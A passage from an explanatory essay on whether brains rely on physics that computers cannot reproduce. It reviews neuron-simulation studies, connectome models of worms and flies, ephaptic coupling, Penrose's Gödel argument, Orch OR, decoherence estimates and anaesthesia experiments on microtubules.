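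He also cited an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. Computing speed per dollar had risen 100,000-fold in the previous 35 years. At that rate, computers would match the brain in about 2022, though Sejnowski suspected that they would need something like optical technology. But the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a silicon chip with a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. The fastest supercomputer passed 10<sup>18</sup> more precise operations a second that year.

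Dennett was willing to bet a considerable sum that anything getting about in the world as cleverly as C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, would be controlled by an organic brain. His reason was that chips would be too slow. As of 2026, programs on digital chips hold conversations in real time and write software, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic. Nobody has built a robot with C-3PO's all-round ability to cope with unfamiliar places, so Dennett hasn't clearly lost his bet, but his reason for it looks much weaker than it did in 1987.

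None of this counts against S, because S is about content and these systems are evidence only of competence. They also don't copy the brain's processing, so they leave open whether a chip could carry out that processing in real time. The answer depends on what a neuron computes, and "operation" is too vague a unit to measure that. A synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, may do more or less than a chip does in one multiplication.

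### How complicated is one neuron?

In the simplest models, called integrate-and-fire models, a neuron adds its inputs to a running total that slowly decays, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A real neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs spread over a tree of branches called dendrites, where nearby inputs can strengthen or weaken one another.

In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) measured how much this adds. His thesis includes a 2021 paper with Idan Segev and Michael London, in which they asked how large an artificial neural network has to be to copy one neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex for more than 200 simulated hours. They then trained networks on the results to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond, and tested them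 on new inputs.

A network with a single hidden unit was enough to copy an integrate-and-fire neuron. Copying the cortical cell required a network with seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in total, and access to the last 153 milliseconds of input. If we pick one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it didn't, this network gives the first a higher probability of firing about 99% of the time. In its *In the Spotlight*, the researchers' institute, ELSC, puts the general result at 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for one cortical neuron.

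Much of the difficulty came from one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor. This receptor lets current into the cell when it receives a chemical signal, but the amount depends strongly on the voltage of the surrounding membrane. The effect of one input therefore depends on nearby inputs on the same branch. When Beniaguev and his co-authors removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could copy it. So Dennett was right to suspect that molecular details affect what a neuron computes. But NMDA receptors combine inputs over tens of milliseconds, which is very slow for a chip, so they don't support his suggestion that molecules might be faster than electronics.

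Human neurons seem to be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies the same method to human and rat neurons from the upper layers of the cortex, and finds that networks of every depth copied the human cell less accurately than the rat one.

The size of the network needed also depends on its type. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) copied the same rat cell to the same standard with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for the seven-layer network. The seven-layer network had no memory, so it had to compute each output afresh from the recent inputs. A neuron carries traces of its past in its voltages and chemical concentrations. Spieler and colleagues gave their network slowly fading memories too, and found that about 20 were enough. Their smallest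 version also added up neighbouring inputs before doing anything more complicated with them, roughly as a dendrite does.

We can use these figures to roughly estimate the computation needed to simulate the human cortex, which has about 16 billion neurons. Suppose each neuron is as complicated as the rat cell, and the computer does one multiplication and one addition per adjustable number every millisecond.

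| How we copy each neuron | Operations a second for one neuron | For the whole cortex | H100 chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 320,000 |
| Network with memories | 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | About 260 |

Both totals are far above Sejnowski's 10<sup>15</sup>, which Dennett had warned might be too low by orders of magnitude. The computing power needed could be higher still, because the table leaves out learning and signaling between neurons, and chips rarely reach their peak speed. It could also be lower if someone finds a better kind of network. Nobody could have predicted the thousandfold difference between the rows by looking at the neuron alone.

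These experiments show that copying a neuron takes a lot of computation. They couldn't have shown that it is impossible, because the networks copied a simulated neuron that already ran on a digital computer. Only studies of living neurons could show whether they do something that the simulation leaves out.

### The energy argument

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip can use about 700 watts, so even the 260 chips in the table's second row would need about 180 kilowatts, roughly the power used by 9,000 brains.

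The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that differences like this undermine the idea that thinking doesn't depend on any particular material. He reasoned that real information processing needs energy, and that a system's energy needs depend on what it is made of, so information processing depends on the material too. Part of his evidence was neuromorphic chips, which have circuits that imitate neurons more closely than those of ordinary computers do and can use less energy on some tasks.

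Glen Anderson's water adder and an electronic adder need different amounts of energy because they are made of different materials, but both get 21 when they add 9 and 12. Addition depends on its material in the sense that the material affects how much energy it takes. Functionalists need only deny that addition depends on its material in the stronger sense that some materials can't do it at all. The neuromorphic chips Thagard discusses don't show dependence in the stronger sense either, since they are usually made of silicon, and they suggest that silicon could come to need less energy for this kind of processing.

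His argument is stronger against people who too quickly infer that something will happen because it is possible. Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a simulation, for example, depends on someone being able to run enormous numbers of simulated minds. Anyone who makes a prediction like this should estimate how much electricity it would require. But that requirement supports only the practical version of the brain-physics objection.

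### Electric fields between neurons

Neurons also affect one another without synapses. When many neurons are active together, they create a weak electric field in the fluid around them, and the field slightly changes the voltage across every membrane it reaches. Researchers call this ephaptic coupling.

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) studied how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex, using up to 12 electrodes at once in and around the cells. They blocked the synapses with drugs so that any effect had to come from the field. They applied weak oscillating fields, similar in strength to those in a living brain. The fields changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than half a millivolt, which is too little to make a resting neuron fire.

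But when a current from another electrode was already making a neuron fire, the field changed the timing of its spikes. The number of spikes stayed about the same, and more of them came at a particular point in the field's cycle. This effect was strongest for fields with fewer than eight cycles a second. A field with one cycle a second could also make four neighbouring neurons fire closer together in time.

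Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to brain slices in a dish. *Fields or firings*, which compares electric-field and spike-based theories, describes experiments that found field effects in anaesthetised rats. In the cerebellum, one large neuron's spike can sometimes set off a spike in its neighbour and reset the neighbour's rhythm, according to *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum*. A model in which neurons interact only through synapses would miss these effects.

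Modellers can add electric fields to a simulation of neurons. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, simulate neurons together with the fluid around them, so that each affects the other at every step. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* simulates a bundle of 100 nerve fibres with and without the term for the field. The fibres fired less synchronously without it. So if fields matter because they change when neurons fire, a computer can account for them with a more detailed model and doesn't need the brain's physics.

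The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden gives fields a much bigger role. On his theory, conscious experience *is* the brain's electromagnetic field, or at least the part of the field that influences what neurons do. He thinks this explains how experience can be unified. The information in a brain is scattered over billions of neurons, but a field combines their contributions into a single physical thing. Ordinary chips would lack this unity, because engineers design them so that stray fields don't interfere.

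McFadden goes further than Searle by naming a process, saying what it contributes, and explaining why a computer lacks it. The evidence is the weak point. Experiments show that fields affect the timing of spikes, as his theory requires, since otherwise our experiences could not affect what we say. But we would expect the same effect if fields were one more influence on neurons and had no special connection with experience. A simulation can also reproduce that effect, though not the field itself, just as simulated rain isn't wet. If McFadden says that the field must be real, whatever a simulated one makes the simulated neurons do, he has a Type A view with all its problems about testing. Even then, he would have ruled out only ordinary digital hardware, and an engineer could try to build a machine that used real fields.

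### Signals that the wiring diagram leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists mapped the connections between them decades ago. If we could predict any nervous system's activity from its wiring, we might expect it to be this one's.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how signals pass between a worm's neurons. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to a certain kind of light and glow when active. In 113 of these worms, they switched on neurons in the head one at a time and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs in total. In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, one neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the other.

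They then compared the results with a computer model based on the wiring. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but its predictions of the size of each response were worse than guessing the average every time. Adjusting the strength of each connection to fit the measurements improved the model, though it still matched them poorly.

Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to neurons not connected to the one that released them. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release chemicals in this way. They found 53 pairs of neurons in which the signal passed reliably in normal worms but was missing in the mutants. Some of these signals took less than a second, which is faster than a gradual change in the worm's overall state.

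The worms in this experiment couldn't move, and even when free they were much less active than normal ones. Randi and colleagues also point out that drifting chemicals may work better as signals in a worm than in a mammal, because they could be slower or weaker in a larger brain. So we can't assume that neuropeptides do as much of the fast signalling in our brains.

The worm shows that a wiring diagram can leave out information that the nervous system uses, but this doesn't mean that a computer can't use it. When Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the responses they had measured, it predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on wiring did. More recently, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of a small group of neurons that control movement. The modellers stimulated the model's neurons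 one at a time to produce a map to compare with the measured one.

### A fly's brain made of identical neurons

A much simpler model works surprisingly well in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated a fly's central brain with 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons. The model includes which neurons connect, how strongly, and whether each one excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. It ignores the neurons' shapes, their chemical differences, and any signals outside the synapses. Shiu and colleagues took all the other physical values from earlier work, leaving only the strength per synapse to adjust.

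When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis to feed. In the simulation, activating the neurons that taste sugar also activated the neuron that lifts the proboscis. This depended on the actual wiring, because it happened in every run with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 runs after Shiu and colleagues shuffled them.

They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types. Since only 14 types had any effect, always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 92. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were correct, or 84% without this experiment. The 84% is probably the fairer figure.

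Some of the model's correct predictions were far from obvious. One group of touch-sensitive neurons has 78 synapses onto a neuron that helps to trigger grooming, but the model predicted that the group would barely activate it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. However, the model missed the effect of a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides. It also mispredicted the effect of a neuron that probably acts by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons, because the simulated neurons are all silent until stimulated, so there was no activity to inhibit.

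Wiring-based predictions did well in the fly and badly in the worm partly because the researchers asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly wanted to know *whether* a neuron would respond or a fly would move, in circuits that run fairly directly from the senses to the muscles. Randi and colleagues compared the *size* of the response in every pair of neurons they measured. How much detail a model needs depends on what it has to predict, so success in predicting a fly's proboscis movements doesn't tell us how much detail a model of human conversation would need.

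Shiu and colleagues mention a study in which other researchers used their model to find neurons that control walking. In *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila*, Walker, Peña-Garcia and Devineni (2025) traced the pathways for four kinds of taste through the whole fly brain and found that they stay largely separate at first and mix more at the next stage. They also used computer simulations to predict activity from the connections. Such predictions can guide experiments, but only measurements in real flies can show whether wiring is enough.

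### Electronic neurons in living circuits

Philosophers often imagine replacing neurons with chips. A simulation might predict what a neuron does without being able to take its place among living neurons. Researchers have tried such a replacement on a small scale.

In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron and connected it to living neurons in a small lobster circuit that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Signals could pass in both directions. In preparations where the living circuit had lost its normal rhythm, adding the electronic neuron restored the rhythm.

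For this rhythm, the electronic neuron only had to match a living neuron's voltage from moment to moment. It didn't have to produce any of a real neuron's chemicals. In 2019, a group led by Alain Nogaret matched individual neurons more closely. They built silicon circuits to imitate neurons from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and from the part of the brain that controls breathing. The circuits responded to a wide range of electrical inputs almost exactly as the living cells did.

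These devices were analog circuits designed to behave like particular neurons, so they are better evidence that a different material can replace neurons than that a program can. An experiment reported by Theodore Berger and colleagues in 2011 is more relevant to programs. Rats had to remember which lever they had just been shown and then press the other one. The researchers used a computer model to predict the pattern of activity in one part of the hippocampus from the activity in another part. The rats did worse at the task when a drug blocked transmission between neurons there, and improved again when the researchers stimulated the hippocampus with patterns from the model.

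All three experiments show that an electronic device can do part of the job of a neuron or circuit, but not that it could do the whole job, or do it everywhere. The lobster circuit only repeats a rhythm, and the rats relied on the rest of their brains to use the artificial signal. Nobody has replaced enough of any brain to learn whether the missing chemistry would eventually cause problems.

### Can a neuron's job be separated from the neuron?

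The philosopher Rosa Cao suspects that the missing chemistry would cause a lot of trouble. In 2022, she questioned the assumption that each neuron has a functional role that something very different could take over. Besides receiving and sending spikes, neurons respond to hormones, release neuropeptides, change their own connections, and give off gases such as nitric oxide, which pass through the membranes of nearby cells. The more of this we count as part of a neuron's role, the fewer things could play that role, and a device that did all of it might have to be very like a neuron.

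Cao argues, without rejecting functionalism, that functionalists who take the details of function seriously should expect fewer materials to work than Putnam did. The worm experiment gives her some support. RID, one of the neurons that Randi and colleagues studied, has only a few weak connections, but many other neurons respond when it fires. A chip that copied only RID's electrical connections would lose most of these effects.

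But her argument is stronger against replacing neurons one by one than against simulating a whole brain. A chip among living neurons has to release real neuropeptides because the neurons around it respond to them. In a simulation of the whole brain, the program only has to track how much neuropeptide reaches each neuron and what it does there. This might take a great deal of extra detail and could require an enormous amount of computation, but nothing in the list of things neurons do makes it impossible.

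We also need to know which of a neuron's effects contribute to understanding. We know much less about a neuron's function than about a heart's, so Cao is right that we can't assume spikes are all that matter, but we also can't assume that nitric oxide is essential. The lobster experiment suggests that we can settle such questions one function at a time, at least for functions we can measure.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru go further than Cao and argue that brains and digital computers compute in different ways. Their view of consciousness, which they call biological computationalism, has three main parts. First, brains mix discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous ones, such as changing voltages and spreading chemicals. Second, brains don't have separate levels like a computer's software and hardware, because events among molecules, cells and whole networks constantly shape one another.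 Third, brains work this way because they had to evolve to use energy efficiently. Milinkovic and Aru think that consciousness depends on this kind of computation, and conclude that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious.

A digital computer can approximate a continuous process by taking small enough steps, as models of neurons and electric fields already do. Whether a brain could depend on exact values that no digital machine can represent is a question about the limits of computation. If the brain doesn't depend on such values, simulating its mixture of discrete and continuous events requires more detail and computing power, and its need to save energy is another reason to expect a simulation to require a lot of computation.

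The evidence on the claim about levels is mixed. The worm's neuropeptides and the NMDA receptors show that small physical details can change what a neuron or a network does. But Spieler and colleagues replaced a detailed simulation of ion channels with a model that has 8,000 parameters and lost very little accuracy, and the fly model worked well with neurons that had almost no internal detail. Beniaguev suggests in his thesis that evolution may favour clean divisions between levels because each part can then improve without disrupting the others, though he labels this loosely grounded intuition. His example is the spike, which gives very different neurons a common way to communicate.

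Even if Milinkovic and Aru are right about how brains compute, they still need evidence that consciousness comes and goes with the kind of computation they describe, because theirs looks like a Type B view in Klatzmann and Doerig's terms. Predicting spikes, proboscis movements or stomach rhythms more accurately won't provide that evidence. Those experiments measure how much detail a model needs to reproduce a neuron's activity or an animal's behaviour, and consciousness might need more detail than that, or less.

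Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from outward behaviour down to the organisation of a living body. They treat claims about special materials as limits on what could realise the organisation at a given level. In their illustrative cases for today's language models, the probability that such a system is conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that these figures follow from assumptions chosen for illustration, and that much of the difference comes from which level someone already thinks is the right one.

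## Whether brains use physics that no computer can reproduce

Electric fields, neuropeptides and NMDA receptors make a brain harder to simulate, but a computer with enough time and memory could simulate them all. A brain process would rule out understanding in computers in principle only if it affected what people think in a way that no digital computation could match. If brains relied on such a process, computers might fall short of people even in competence.

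### What computers can't compute

A function pairs each input with an output, as doubling pairs 3 with 6. It is computable if some mechanical procedure gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. In 1936 Turing made the idea of a mechanical procedure precise by describing an idealised machine with unlimited time and memory. A digital computer can compute whatever his machine can, unless it runs out of memory or time.

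Turing also proved that some functions aren't computable. One example comes from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually halt on a given input. A program that counts upwards until it passes 100 will halt, while one that searches for an even number that is also odd will run forever. No program can give the correct answer for every program and input.

The original Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following rules mechanically. The bolder *physical* Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. If the process involves chance, the machine has to get the probabilities right but doesn't have to predict each outcome. Nobody has proved the physical thesis or found a process that violates it. If it is true, a computer could in principle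 reproduce everything a brain does to control a body, though the computer might still lack content or conscious grasp.

### Infinitely precise neurons

The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, whereas a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that this difference could matter in an ideal case, where the connection strengths in a network of simple artificial neurons can be any real numbers. Some of these networks compute functions that no Turing machine can.

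The networks' extra power comes from the digits of their connection strengths. Suppose someone numbers all possible programs and picks a strength whose first digit is 1 if the first program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on forever. The network can then solve the halting problem by reading off the right digit, but only because the answers were in the number from the start. If every connection strength is a ratio of two whole numbers, the networks can compute only what Turing machines can.

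Brains are also noisy. Channels in a neuron's membrane open and close at random, and synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a tiny amount of a fairly general kind of noise removes the advantage of infinite precision. Their noisy networks could do no more than a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is weaker than a Turing machine.

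A formula from Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives a sense of how little a noisy signal can carry. If a signal has average power *S* and the noise is random with a bell-shaped distribution and power *N*, each sample of the signal can carry at most

½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*) bits.

If the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise, this comes to ½ log<sub>2</sub>(101), or about 3.3 bits. That is enough to tell apart about ten levels of the signal, which a computer can label with four binary digits. To carry the 16 bits that a music CD stores per sample, the signal would have to be about four billion times as powerful as the noise.

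What looks like noise in a brain may be part of the signal, but anyone who argues this would need to find something in the brain that responds to it. If it is noise, a programmer can add random numbers with the same statistics. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński think that brains may go beyond ordinary computation, but they don't expect continuous signals at the synapses to be the reason, because a synapse releases its chemicals in discrete packets.

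### Chaos and the weather

Small errors matter more in a chaotic system, because they grow. Suppose we take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, we get 0.84, then about 0.54, then about 0.99. If we start from 0.300001 instead, the gap between the two sequences roughly doubles per step on average, and after about 20 steps they no longer resemble each other. A computer that rounds to 15 or 16 digits will produce values that no longer resemble the true sequence after about 50 steps.

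The sequence is still computable, because roughly one extra binary digit of precision for each step keeps the calculation accurate for as long as we like. But nobody could measure a real brain's starting state precisely enough to do this.

Long-run patterns are also much easier to reproduce than particular sequences. From almost any starting point, the numbers in the example fall below 0.25 a third of the time. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that tiny numerical differences soon lead to completely different weather forecasts, but computer models still capture the size and speed of hurricanes and the way they form. A chaotic system stays within a limited set of states called an attractor. A simulated brain might likewise drift away from the original but still keep whatever matters for consciousness.

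Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a digital computer might not reproduce the brain's chaos exactly. But they ask why chaos should be crucial for consciousness if an exact copy of the atmosphere's chaos isn't crucial for forming a hurricane. It may be that people are conscious only when their brains are in the right part of the attractor. That could be tested, but it would be a claim about which states the brain is in, and a digital model might reach those states too.

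Understanding doesn't seem to depend on the brain following one exact trajectory. Suppose a woman has just read the story about the burned hamburger, and a chance collision between molecules makes one of her neurons fire slightly late. A minute later, her brain is in a different state than it would otherwise have been, and she answers "No, he walked out" instead of "No, it was burned". She understood the story either way, although the exact trajectory would matter to someone trying to predict her words.

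The comparison with climate is limited, because a model could match the brain's average firing rates, and so its "climate" in one sense, but have no memory of the hamburger and fail to answer the question. A simulated reader has to preserve the patterns that connect what she read with what she says. How much detail this requires is an open question, but chaos alone is no reason to think a computer can't preserve those patterns.

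### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding really does go beyond computation. He relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel considered formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. He showed that if such a system is consistent and can handle basic arithmetic, there are true arithmetical statements that it can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had used the theorem against mechanical theories of mind in 1961. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a version based on the halting problem, which goes roughly like this:

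1. Suppose a mathematician's ability to see that certain programs run forever comes from a program in her brain, called A. Given another program and its input, A halts only when it has concluded that the other program will run forever.
2. We can write a program K that takes the text of any program and uses A to check whether that program runs forever when given its own text. K halts if A does.
3. Now give K its own text. If A concluded that K runs forever, A would halt, so K would halt too, and A would be wrong.
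4. So if A is never wrong, it never reaches a conclusion about K, and K runs forever.
5. The mathematician can follow these steps and see that K runs forever, but A can't reach that conclusion. So her ability doesn't come from A.

Since A could be any program, Penrose concluded that no program could account for mathematical understanding.

The main objection is to the last step. The mathematician has shown only that *if* A is never wrong, then K runs forever, which a computer can also prove. To conclude that K runs forever, she has to know that A is never wrong. But if A produces her own mathematical judgements, it would be immensely complicated, and she might not recognise a printout of it as a description of herself, let alone be able to check it for mistakes.

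She might also be wrong about her own reliability. Gottlob Frege tried to base arithmetic on a few logical principles he thought were secure, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. But it is hard to see how an argument about an idealised mathematician who never makes an uncorrected error could show what physics happens in actual brains. Chalmers argued in a 1995 review that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines.

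A mathematician answers only a finite number of questions in her life, and for any finite list of answers there is a program that produces it. So even a perfect record couldn't show that she was doing something non-computable. Penrose's case therefore depends on the theoretical argument, which most logicians and philosophers who have written about it think fails.

### Quantum collapse in microtubules

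If thought is non-computable, some physical process in the brain must be too. Penrose looked for such a process in quantum mechanics. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of states, such as two different locations. Anyone who measures the object finds only one of those states. Physicists call this change the collapse of the superposition, and in the textbook account its result is random.

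Penrose proposed that superpositions collapse on their own, without anyone measuring them, because of gravity. He also suggested that the result is neither random nor computable. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Together they developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, where "reduction" means collapse:

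1. The walls of a microtubule consist of a protein called tubulin. Each tubulin can be in one of two states, or in a superposition of both. Early versions of the theory said that the states were shapes of the protein, but *Neuronal Microtubules and Radiofrequency Waves* describes them as two arrangements of its electric charge.
2. A gel of another protein, actin, forms around the microtubules and shields them. More and more tubulins join a single superposition, possibly across thousands of neurons.
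3. The superposition lasts for a time *t* = ħ/*E*<sub>G</sub>. Here ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and *E*<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements of mass. More tubulins make *E*<sub>G</sub> larger, so a larger superposition collapses sooner.
4. At the collapse, each tubulin settles into one state, in a way no computer could calculate. The person has a moment of conscious experience.
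5. The gel turns back to liquid, the new states influence how the neurons fire, and the cycle starts again.

The original theory had about 40 collapses a second, to match a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity that some researchers link to consciousness. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), each collapse would involve about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins, and the superposition would have to last 25 milliseconds. A later version has ten million collapses a second, so the superposition needs to last only 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds, but it has to include about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins, 50,000 times as many. Since seeing something takes hundreds of milliseconds, Hameroff and Penrose also suggested that oscillations with slightly different frequencies combine to produce slower rhythms, as two nearly identical musical notes produce a slow beat.

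### How long a superposition could last

Quantum superpositions are fragile because their surroundings disturb them. If an ion is in two places at once, a passing molecule will bounce off differently depending on where the ion is, and so carry away information about its position. The superposition then stops having any detectable effect. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is why many quantum computers operate near absolute zero.

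In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would decohere. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would each be both inside and outside the cell, in positions roughly 10 nanometres apart. He also did the calculation for a pulse of electric charge moving along a microtubule, in a superposition of two positions. Hagan and his co-authors replied with much longer estimates for microtubules.

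| What is in superposition | Source | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds |
| A pulse of charge in a microtubule | Tegmark | 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds |
| Tubulin in a microtubule | Hagan and colleagues | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds |
| Microtubules in an actin gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> seconds |

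For comparison, a neuron takes about 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> seconds to fire. Hagan and colleagues agreed that a whole neuron couldn't stay in a superposition, but said that no current theory needed it to. They mainly objected that Tegmark had tested the wrong model of a microtubule. He assumed that the two positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of the tube. In Orch OR, each atomic nucleus is displaced only by about its own width, some ten million times less. This accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. Hagan and colleagues also treated tubulin as having separated positive and negative charges rather than an overall charge, and allowed for the surrounding fluid weakening electric forces.

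Tegmark's formula also predicts that superpositions break down faster as the temperature falls, the opposite of what physicists observe. Hagan and colleagues took this as a sign that his reasoning was flawed. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that they were wrong about the temperature range to which his calculation applies.

Hagan and colleagues were right that a calculation about one model doesn't refute another. But their longest decoherence times depend on the gel protecting the microtubules from everything within hundreds of nanometres, and nobody has measured that protection in a living brain. Tegmark also argued that any protected quantum system would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons. To allow for this, Orch OR proposes that the gel dissolves after each collapse, so the theory depends on a precisely timed cycle of isolation and contact.

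Later work has questioned whether decoherence times can settle the matter. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) argues that these times describe a superposition left alone. Since anything in a brain interacts with its surroundings repeatedly, it proposes counting rounds of interaction instead. It takes no side on whether brains use quantum effects. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of almost the same title, defends a different quantum theory, in which thoughts influence the brain despite rapid decoherence. Tegmark's figures therefore count mainly against theories that need long-lasting superpositions, such as Orch OR.

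### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Orch OR makes the testable prediction that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum effects in microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. They then gave them isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and timed how long the rats took to stop turning over when placed on their backs. Seven of the eight rats took longer than they had before the drug, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds. The people doing the timing didn't know which rats had received the drug.

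The experiment's weakness is that every rat's drug sessions came after its drug-free sessions, and rats can become more tolerant of isoflurane with repeated exposure. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But when they left out eight unusual sessions, the likely range for the whole effect fell to 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain most or all of it. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in later sessions than in their first ones, though over a longer period. A group of untreated rats on the same schedule would have made the result much easier to interpret.

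Other studies offer some support. *Conscious active inference II* cites a 2025 experiment in which drugs that act on microtubules changed how mice responded to isoflurane. It also cites work on tadpoles and a study of surgical patients that found slight resistance to anaesthesia in those who had received chemotherapy drugs that stabilise microtubules. Khan and colleagues note, though, that the amount of anaesthetic used during the patients' surgery didn't differ significantly.

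Even if microtubules affect anaesthesia, the effect needn't be quantum. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, and a drug that disrupted this transport could weaken signals between neurons. Isoflurane also has many other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* points to a channel that releases calcium inside cells. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis* reports that mice also become resistant to volatile anaesthetics when researchers destroy a group of inhibitory neurons. Supporters of Orch OR answer that decades of work on receptors have produced no unified explanation of anaesthesia (*The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*). That leaves room for microtubules, but anaesthesia might involve several mechanisms.

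Experiments on microtubules outside the body give more direct evidence of quantum effects. When researchers shine ultraviolet light on a microtubule, the energy can pass from one part of a tubulin to another. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* cites measurements in which the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres, but only 5.8 with isoflurane and 5.6 with another anaesthetic, etomidate. Ma and Wang say the effect lasts around 10<sup>−8</sup> seconds and think it is more naturally explained as quantum than as classical. But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than one tubulin pair, which is about 8 nanometres long, and Orch OR needs a superposition across billions of tubulins in many neurons.

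In another experiment, large networks of microtubules emitted light cooperatively at room temperature. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic to Orch OR, proposes checking whether anaesthetics reduce this effect reversibly and in proportion to the dose. That test would be useful, but it would still take place outside the brain. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* concludes that there is no good evidence of long-lasting superpositions in microtubules at body temperature, and that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing in them in a living animal. Ma and Wang think that research on quantum consciousness has become more testable, but that no existing theory is convincing on all three of physical feasibility, testability and how its quantum process would produce experience.

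### Three claims about quantum physics

People who say "the brain is quantum" may mean that quantum effects occur in neurons, that these effects affect thought, or that they let brains do something no computer could.

Quantum effects occur in neurons. Quantum mechanics explains how atoms bond, so it applies to every molecule in a neuron and every transistor in a chip.

It is not known whether distinctively quantum effects influence thought. Orch OR proposes that they do, and so does the physicist Matthew Fisher, who suggests that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms could store quantum information for seconds or longer because a property called spin is well protected from its surroundings. Ma and Wang describe a mouse experiment that tested a related prediction. Lowering the animals' calcium deepened anaesthesia and adding calcium reversed this, but calcium with nuclear spin worked no differently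 from calcium without it. But forms of xenon with nuclear spin are weaker anaesthetics in mice than forms without it. This suggests that spin may matter, though chemical reactions that depend on spin could explain the difference without Fisher's mechanism.

Researchers in the separate field of "quantum cognition" use the mathematics of quantum theory to model human judgements, because people's answers to two questions can depend on which is asked first. As *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) explains, their models don't assume any quantum processes in the brain.

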